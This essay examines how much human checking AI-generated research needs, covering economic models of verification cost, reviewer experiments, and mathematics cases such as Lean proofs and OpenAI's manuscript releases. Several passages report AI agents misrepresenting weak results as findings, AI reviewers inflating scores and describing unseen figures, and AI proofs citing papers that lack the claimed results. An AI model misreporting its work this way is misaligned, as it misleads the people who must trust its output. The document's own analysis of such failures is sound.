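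Jones also warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner. A field needs nearly every link to improve before discovery speeds up greatly, whereas damage to a single link can be very costly. The warning applies to unchecked results, because one false result in the wrong place can spoil a long chain of work.

### What it costs to check

In the growth models, checking is one slow task among many. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make it the scarce input. They compare two costs for each task i:

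Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to verify = w × t / E

Here i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest), and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to machines. The verifier's wage is w, and E is the verifier's stock of experience. The feedback time t is how long it takes to find out whether a result was right, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and it checks the output when verification costs less than a budget, B.

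Experts check work faster as they gain experience, but their pay can rise faster still, a problem Catalini and colleagues call "verification cost disease". Suppose a check takes an expert 5 hours at $100 an hour, and the firm's budget is $400. The check costs $500, so the firm skips it. An expert with twice the experience would take half as long, which would cut the cost to $250 at the same hourly rate. If that expert charges $200 an hour, the check costs $500 again.

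Multiplying the whole feedback time by a wage is questionable for science, because a five-year trial delays discovery without occupying an expert for five years. The stated justification is that the verifier remains answerable until the truth is known, but a statistician can check dozens of other studies while the trial follows its patients.

The two costs divide work into four regimes. The task counts below are assumed, and the examples from research are only illustrations.

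| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks out of 100 | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | 40 | A proof in Lean of a short, clear statement |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | 20 | A long data analysis with hundreds of small choices |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | 20 | A delicate dissection that visibly works or fails |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | 20 | Choosing a laboratory's direction for ten years |

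The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table both shares are 60 per cent, so the gap is zero, but agents can still cheaply do 20 tasks whose results nobody will check. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the gap can mislead and that the risk comes from these unchecked tasks. As computing gets cheaper, artisan tasks move into the safe zone and tacit tasks into the risk zone. If agents could do everything in the table cheaply, 60 tasks would be safe and 40 would run unchecked.

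Firms may choose to use agent work that people cannot verify, because they keep the gains from speed while others bear much of the harm. In the model, harmful output is (1 − τ)(1 − v)L, where L is the amount of agent work in use, v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. With L = 100, v = 0.6 and τ = 0.9, 40 units cannot be verified and harmful output is 4 units. If society tolerates no more harm than that, it can use at most 100 units of agent work. Raising the share that people can verify to 0.8 would double that limit to 200.

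### Losing the posts where experts learn

Checking capacity can also shrink over time. Catalini and colleagues assume that people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and that a fraction d of the stock disappears each year through retirement, forgetting or obsolescence. Experience settles at the level where gains equal losses:

E = (routine work + practice) / d

If d is 5 per cent and people do 0.5 units of routine work a year, E settles at 10. If machines take over most of that work and leave people 0.1 units, E eventually falls to 2, and each check costs five times as much at the same wage. The paper calls this the missing junior loop.

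The decline would be slow. On these assumed numbers, a field would still have about 69 per cent of its experience ten years after the cut. A laboratory or company that stopped hiring juniors could save money for a decade before it noticed much difference in its ability to check, and by then it would need years to train replacements.

In the example, 0.4 units a year of simulated work would make up the shortfall and keep E at 10, if simulation taught as much as real work. If it taught half as much, the field would need 0.8 units, and the people practising would have less time for checking. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that practice with AI might compress years of work experience into months. The model can't support that claim, because how much practice teaches is one of its assumptions.

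Experts also speed up their own replacement, an effect called the codifier's curse, because each correction they make to an agent's output can become training data for the next model. This need not hurt human control if the new model makes fewer errors. But an expert's most valuable knowledge may not stay scarce for long, which weakens the financial incentive to spend years acquiring it.

Agrawal and colleagues describe another way the same loss could happen, taken from a 2026 model by Acemoglu and co-authors. In that model, people keep their jobs but put less effort into learning because AI recommendations are so good. Their learning used to add to general knowledge, which can now decline until it collapses. The collapse happens only if the AI is very accurate and people readily cut back their effort.

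### What Catalini, Hui and Wu assume

The widening gap between doing and checking follows largely from how the authors model the two costs. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the basic cost to verify. If it lowered the cost of reliable checking at a similar rate, the gap would not have to widen. The authors discuss AI checkers, but assume that these share the blind spots of the systems they check and that this greatly increases the drift away from human intentions. They don't measure this effect.

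They also take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people do less routine work as automation spreads. They cite falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI as consistent with this last assumption.

The core model's most important omission for the staffing question is volume. Verifying a result costs the same whether agents produce a hundred of that kind or a million, so results never queue for review. Too many results could cause a shortage only by driving up the experts' wage, which the core model holds fixed. The equations also combine human and machine capacity with an elasticity of exactly 1, the value at which the CES table has no ceiling. Although the paper describes verification as a strict cap on the value society gets from AI, output in its equations keeps growing with the amount of agent work unless the verified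 share shrinks just as fast. The model is more useful for predicting which kinds of work will go unchecked than for estimating how many experts a field needs.

### Which scientists gain from AI

Agrawal and colleagues write scientific productivity as α × β × γ × δ, where the factors measure how well a team generates questions, ideas, designs and tests. If AI makes designs ten times as productive and doesn't change the other stages, scientific productivity rises tenfold. This is much more optimistic than Amdahl's law, partly because Agrawal and colleagues assume, for simplicity, a team large enough to run every test it needs. The formula therefore describes a field with no shortage of people.

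They add scarcity in two further models. In one, scientists are either "AI experts", who know both their subject and how to use AI, or know only their subject. Better AI opens more tasks to the AI experts, so a field gains more if more of its scientists are AI experts. In the simplest case, if AI doubles the output of the scientists who can use it and does nothing for the rest, a field gains 10 per cent when a tenth of its scientists are AI experts and 50 per cent when half are. A larger supply of AI experts also reduces the extra pay that a few early adopters could otherwise demand.

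This is a good argument for training, but the model measures output and does not include who checks it. Scientists who learn only to produce more with AI would add to the results waiting for review. Training would ease the shortage only if it also made them better or faster at finding faults.

The other model concerns subject skills, and its measure of productivity depends on how evenly people cover the tasks. Suppose 100 scientists are spread equally over four stages. The geometric mean, a kind of average that small numbers pull down sharply, is 25. If AI draws people into two stages and the numbers become 40, 40, 15 and 5, the mean falls to 18.6, although the field still employs 100 people. Agrawal and colleagues expect something like this in materials science, where AI attracts researchers to design and leaves physical synthesis thinly staffed. They suggest that people in biology may instead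 move towards testing and validation.

All of this assumes that human judgement is indispensable. The chapter openly states an expectation that judgement will remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years, which isn't evidence that it will. Researchers once cited a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, as such evidence. It claimed that AI greatly increased discoveries by materials researchers and most helped those with the judgement to pick out its good suggestions. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper isn't evidence either.

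### More papers, less progress

In all these models, extra correct output is a gain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue on Normal Tech that AI could slow science by helping to produce more papers without more progress. In one of their examples, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could keep improving their predictions by adding circles to their model, and better predictions gave them less reason to question it. AI could help scientists do the same in many fields at once, and checking each prediction would not reveal the problem because the predictions would be right.

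Scientists can read only so many papers, so AI could slow progress by producing more of them, even if every paper is correct. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 2,000 are important, and its scientists can read them all. AI then raises output to 40,000 papers, but the number of important ones stays at 2,000. If the scientists still read 10,000 and can't tell in advance which ones matter, they find only about 500 of the important ones. A good filter would prevent this loss, as would the number of important papers rising in proportion to the total.

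Narayanan and Kapoor offer five lines of evidence that progress was already slowing as output grew. One is a finding by Park and colleagues that papers have become less disruptive, which critics attribute to a plotting bug. Replying to a reader, Narayanan and Kapoor call the finding preliminary and say they don't rely on it alone for that reason. Measures of progress also depend heavily on definitions. Agrawal and colleagues discuss work by Bloom and co-authors, who found that research productivity was falling in one field after another. Bloom's measure counts productivity as constant only if the same number of scientists keeps knowledge growing at the same percentage rate. If 100 scientists add 20 ideas to a stock of 1,000 and later add 30 to a stock of 2,000, the growth rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, so productivity on this measure falls by a quarter even though the scientists are producing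 more ideas.

The claim that AI narrows science is plausible but unsettled. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Hao and co-authors of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. But AI use was also associated with a contraction of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics and a 22 per cent drop in scientists' engagement with one another. The scientists who used AI may already have differed from the rest, and much of the data predates language models. A study by Kusumegi and co-authors covering 2018 to 2024 found that AI-assisted search was associated with a more diverse base of knowledge.

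### Ways around the shortage

AI can reduce the time people spend on checking. In the 100-day project, tools that cut the human part from 20 days to 5 would raise the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 20, a larger gain than any improvement in the other 80 days could bring. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. They are much warier of letting AI do the checking alone. Suppose an AI checker misses 100 of 1,000 false results. A second checker that also misses a tenth, but makes unrelated mistakes, would let only 10 through. If it missed the same results as the first, all 100 would get through and the second check would add nothing. Random checks by experts would show how much real checkers' mistakes overlap.

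Institutions can also redesign the work. If an agent carries out five steps and a person spends two hours checking each, the project takes ten hours of review. Checking only the end product for four hours saves six, provided that errors in the early steps still show at the end. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a theory of how firms redraw jobs by linking tasks in this way. In its model, each firm needs inputs in fixed proportions, but the economy as a whole behaves like a CES function whose parameters depend partly on how work is organised. So σ and the human share can change when work is reorganised, and an estimate from a laboratory that added agents to its old routine could make the bottleneck look more permanent than it is.

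Higher pay could attract more experts, though slowly. If each 1 per cent rise in pay brought in 0.5 per cent more checking hours, quadrupling those hours would require sixteen times the current pay. If it brought in 2 per cent more, double the pay would be enough. The 0.5 per cent figure may be closer for the next year or two, when most extra hours have to come from existing experts, who would give up some of their own research. The 2 per cent figure is more plausible once students have had time to train. There are signs that demand for experts who can check AI's work can rise with AI. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, to validate and interpret its predictions.

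Higher pay for experts also makes each check more expensive, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would buy fewer checks. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose liability rules that would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm its unchecked output causes. A laboratory that expected to pay for its false results would have a reason to raise its checking budget as experts' wages rose.

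## Experiments on how well and how fast people check AI work

The worked cases for the staffing formula assumed that a check takes 20 hours, and mostly assumed that a reviewer who examines a faulty result finds the fault. Controlled studies suggest that the second assumption is badly wrong for ordinary peer review. Far fewer studies have measured how long checking takes. Many of the experiments used human-written papers, so they are only a rough guide to how well people check AI work.

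### How many errors reviewers find

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers plant one in a paper and count the reviews that mention it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified the planted flaw. According to *FLAWS* (2025), expert reviewers in other controlled studies have also missed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

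These reviewers may not have been looking for every error. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. The instruction may matter a lot. *FLAWS* describes a test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review each paper but did better when asked to look for errors. If people respond the same way, changing their instructions would help them find more errors and would be much easier than adding reviewers.

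Reviewers also disagree about whole papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. So acceptance is weak evidence that anyone determined whether a paper is correct.

Software maintainers, who decide what code enters a shared project, are inconsistent too. In METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents and 47 by people, without knowing which were which. Their projects had already adopted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated tests. Still, rejecting good work takes up reviewers' time. If 32 per cent of results came back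 for one more full review, the worked case would need 3,300 experts instead of 2,500.

Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human changes. Some changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests, but it reached that success rate only on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so the result doesn't show how many of the rejected changes they could have fixed after a few comments from a maintainer.

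### How long a check takes

METR's maintainers also recorded how long each review took, but METR didn't report those times. The best available figure comes from an earlier METR trial with 16 developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

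Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20 per cent. If checking time changed in the same proportion, a manager who trusted the developers' later estimate would hire 2,000 experts for the worked case, when the field needed 2,975.

Screen recordings showed that developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of the average two-hour task. Checking probably takes longer in general, because these developers knew the code very well and another developer typically reviewed the finished change. Some of the 11 minutes was spent on output that they threw away, as they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew better. If this held elsewhere, the people best able to check AI's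 work would save the least time by using it, which would make staffing harder. But Becker and colleagues caution against relying on comparisons within such a small trial.

Later tools probably helped more. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

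METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks for this reason, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and their times would be the most useful for estimating how many agents one person can supervise.

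Surveys can't fill the gap. In a May 2026 survey, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest gain in the value of their work of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

### Two papers by AI agents

The closest thing to a measured time for checking research comes from Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents'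 papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistical problems, such as a bug in the surrounding software. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak negative results as findings. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the second question with different software and failed in much the same way.

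Grading took the authors days, even though they had already spent months on the same questions. Most reviewers would have to acquire that background first or grade without it. Bad writing made the work harder. One author complained that he couldn't quickly separate what mattered from noise, even after the agents had rewritten the papers to make them easier to read. Agents could save experts time by reporting their work clearly, even if the research itself were no better.

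The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in the agents' own review rounds and raised many of the same objections as the authors. However, the AI reviews buried the worst problems among minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. The reviewers' objections give some support to the idea that AI could do some of the checking, but they don't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

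AI reviewers can be generous as well. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take a project from idea to paper. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. One of the paper's three AI reviewers gave it a strong accept and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer rated it borderline, noting its limited scope and comparisons mostly with simple alternatives.

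Kirgis and colleagues give good evidence that agents can complete the engineering of a project and still produce research that an expert rejects without hesitation. Detailed logs can show how this happens, but two case studies are too few to show how often. Even if agents succeeded on 78 per cent of such questions, two randomly chosen attempts would both fail about one time in twenty. These two weren't chosen at random. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the expert reviews, and the logs for one of the two papers, so other specialists can judge at least part of the work.

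### Whether AI helps the checker

*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 288 researchers, assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce the numerical results of published social-science articles. Some teams worked without AI, some had help from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, and some gave an AI minimal guidance while it did the checking.

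The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, so the assistant seems to have made people worse at finding them. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. Teams without AI did as well as AI-assisted ones on the more mechanical task of reproducing the published numbers, according to the abstract on a co-author's page. These results may be out of date. *PNAS* published the experiment in May 2026, but Brodeur and colleagues had already circulated their findings in 2025, so the teams must have used older models.

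A much larger trial tested whether AI could improve peer reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, to receive AI feedback. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to point out reviewers' comments that were vague, rude or mistaken about the submitted paper. It was designed not to suggest new criticisms.

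Reviewers updated 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Including reviews that were selected for feedback but never received any, the share is at least 22 per cent. Two researchers compared old and new versions blind and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these cases from reviewers who took up most of the feedback they received. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly.

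The trial shows that AI can help reviewers explain themselves. It didn't measure hours spent or errors found, so it provides little evidence about how many experts a field needs. The feedback may have increased the total work, because it made reviews, authors' rebuttals and reviewers' replies longer. Similarly, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study in which software developers resolved 73.8 per cent of an AI reviewer's comments but took longer to close each proposed change.

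### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, could explain why Brodeur's AI-assisted teams found fewer errors. So could time spent writing prompts, or an assistant that directed them to the wrong parts of the paper. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some experts a paper with a wrong AI verdict and others the same paper with no verdict, and comparing what each group found. None of the experiments described here did this with trained scientists.

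Trained people don't accept everything AI produces. The developers in METR's first trial rejected most of what the AI wrote, and the ICLR reviewers adopted only 17.7 per cent of the suggestions they received. But these rates don't measure how well people choose, because a reviewer who rejects four suggestions in five could still accept a wrong one.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 46 per cent of software developers were often concerned that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study, suggests why this could happen even among good programmers. Understanding code takes effort, and earlier research found that developers tend to avoid that effort when finishing the task is the priority. More training wouldn't remove the pressure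 to avoid it if an employer rewards only finished tasks.

### How many errors AI finds alone

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers and tested whether several leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, because they often missed different errors. The seven errors that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information. AI checkers may therefore share a weakness in noticing missing information, and a human reviewer could usefully concentrate on looking for it.

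The share of errors found depends heavily on the system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors. Two open-weights models tuned for reviewing found fewer than 3 per cent of all errors, even in machine learning, their own field. A tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41 per cent of the errors in astrophysics. It also recommended accepting early drafts by the two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and both agents gave this praise too much weight.

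*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had shown them. When given the real figures, they gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much expert time the AI systems would save. If the pooled systems raised 20 false alarms per paper and an expert needed 15 minutes to dismiss each one, this would take 5 hours per paper, and 10,000 papers would require 313 experts. With 80 false alarms per paper, it would take 20 hours, as long as the full review that the AI was supposed to replace.

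### What the measurements do to the staffing estimate

Little of this evidence concerns how people check the work of 2026 models. Kirgis and colleagues tested such models, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included GPT-5.5, but they mainly measured the quality of agents' papers and the errors that AI finds. The experiments that compared people working with and without AI used tools from 2025 or earlier. ICML, another machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial in 2026, but the trial compared policies on how reviewers may use AI. Only Kirgis and colleagues report a time for checking a 2026 model's work, which they give as "days".

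The table changes one assumption at a time in the worked case of 10,000 results a year. In it, "days" means two to five working days. The 38 and 39 per cent figures are the extremes of the confidence intervals in METR's two trials. They apply to whole programming tasks, so using them for checking is a guess. The last three rows show how many reviewers each result would need for a 90 per cent chance that at least one notices a fault.

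| Assumption | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| Original case: two reviewers, 20 hours each | 2,500 |
| A check takes 11 minutes | 23 |
| A check takes two working days (16 hours) | 2,000 |
| A check takes five working days (40 hours) | 5,000 |
| AI cuts checking time by 38 per cent | 1,550 |
| AI lengthens checking time by 39 per cent | 3,475 |
| Each reviewer finds 71 per cent of faults (2 reviewers) | 2,500 |
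| Each reviewer finds half of faults (4 reviewers) | 5,000 |
| Each reviewer finds 1 fault in 79 (181 reviewers) | 226,250 |

The estimate depends heavily on the kind of work. The low figure of 23 is for small changes to familiar code and can't be applied to reviewing research papers. For a given kind of work, uncertainty about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down changes the estimate by a factor of about two, and uncertainty about how many faults people notice can change it far more. The last three rows assume that reviewers miss faults independently of one another. The real numbers would be higher, because faults that are hard for one expert to spot are usually hard for the next.

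Nobody would assign 181 reviewers to a paper, and if experts noticed only one fault in 79, checking a sample would fail too. If 1 per cent of results were faulty, the field would need about 23,700 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one fault, but it produces only 10,000 results a year. If reviewers noticed every fault, 299 checks would be enough. Before hiring anyone, the field would have to change what reviewers do, for example by telling them to look for errors and giving them the data, the code and enough time. These experiments did not measure how many faults experts would find under those conditions, which is the most valuable number missing from them.

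## Field evidence from mathematics

Checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory, so mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or for time on an instrument. Computers can also do part of the checking, so we can see what is left for people. Most other sciences have neither advantage, so mathematics is probably one of the easier fields in which to keep up with AI. AI companies tested this in 2026 by releasing hundreds of proofs, some too long for any referee to read.

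### What Lean settles

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. An author can skip a step by writing the keyword "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but a program can search for both. With these checks, nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A programmer who forgot to require that the two numbers be prime could get a valid certificate for something trivial. Somebody also has to judge whether the result matters. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that bugs in the kernel could let invalid reasoning through, and that people have used Lean to prove "junk"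 theorems. Running several independently written checkers greatly reduces the risk from kernel bugs but does nothing to prevent junk theorems.

Until recently, formalising a hard proof took too much labour to be a general solution. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines, by following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof. Formalisation now takes less labour, but people can't necessarily read the resulting proofs. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes machine-generated proofs about 445 algebraic structures. A person can read the median proof, which has 334 lines, but not the longest, which has 333,557.

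### How long experts take to grade a proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, offers a rare chance to estimate how long this checking takes. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so an AI system can't look up the answers. *First Proof* (2026) set out the first ten problems in February without a formal grading scheme. Participants ran their own systems, and mathematicians discussed the results online. According to Harvard FAS, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models had produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten problems, of which two held up under expert review.

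OpenAI tried the same problems with an internal model and at first believed that its proof of the second was probably right. After outside mathematicians examined the proof, the company said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was wrong. This left five proofs that the company thought were very likely correct.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where these referees graded 39 solutions, each at most 12 pages long, by four AI systems. If each referee worked eight hours a day, the group spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours on each solution. Two or three referees read each solution, so a single check took roughly four to six hours, compared with the 20 hours assumed in the worked case for the staffing formula.

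The conditions were favourable, since a referee could learn the background to one problem and use it on as many as four solutions, and the organisers already knew that a short proof existed. Even so, the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to fill the 30 places, and they gave each referee some research funding. The referees often found that AI solutions went through routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones, where errors are most likely. The solutions sometimes supported those hard steps by citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

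Reviewers met again on 8 and 9 October to grade a third batch. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine of the ten problems, two more than in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and cost $36 for the whole set, compared with $117 for the company's June entry. The price fell by more than two thirds in four months, but grading still took 30 people two days. At an assumed $100 an hour, 12 hours of expert time cost $1,200, while the solution itself cost $3.60.

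In the third batch, a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading a bad proof part of the test. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. At 12 hours of checking per solution, the five blank answers saved the referees about 60 hours.

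### From one disproof to 722 manuscripts

In May, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long. Human mathematicians adapted its main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that the disproof inspired. People who build on a short proof have to follow it closely, so they do much of the checking in the course of work they want to do anyway.

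The same proof takes 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI explains that the 18-page version could cite a deep theorem that Lean's standard library didn't contain, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 per cent, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The full solutions would amount to about 6 per cent of the problems tried. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results.

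OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release. The share with faults is probably higher, because nobody could have refereed most of the manuscripts in a few days.

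OpenAI's repository lists Lean proofs for 300 (42 per cent) of the remaining 719 results. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### A verified theorem with an unverified paper

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. The paper and the Lean code should have presented the same argument, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared them and found that they do not correspond.

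Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that proof in Lean. The claim is true, because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the faulty proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the written proof would have wrongly believed that proof was correct.

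One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. The paper and the Lean version also state and prove a bound on pressure differently.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore looks safe. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma with four derivatives can't rely on the certificate and has to referee that part of the paper, so having formal proofs for 42 per cent of results doesn't reduce the reading by 42 per cent.

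Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so faithful translation is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result concerns all possible texts, and doesn't prevent a specialist or an AI model from comparing one paper with its code. After Bastounis and colleagues had picked out the lemma and told ChatGPT they were worried about it, ChatGPT found the mismatch in under three and a half minutes.

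### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists successfully use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence part.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's timetable in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The model produced a written proof on 9 September, and the formalisation was complete on 16 October. OpenAI gave the 1,147 pages to David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, and four colleagues (Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov), who kept them private while they assessed the claim. A group of mathematicians that was formed to advise OpenAI on releasing results called for the details to be published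 immediately.

On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee's five members had checked whether the formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They had checked what Lean can't and relied on Lean for the rest.

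Woit disputes whether the theorem answers the prize question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak existence", a kind of proof that produces a theory without establishing enough of its properties. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Witten calls the result a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a theorem can be important without being the one the prize requires. Checking the million lines again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the theorem means.

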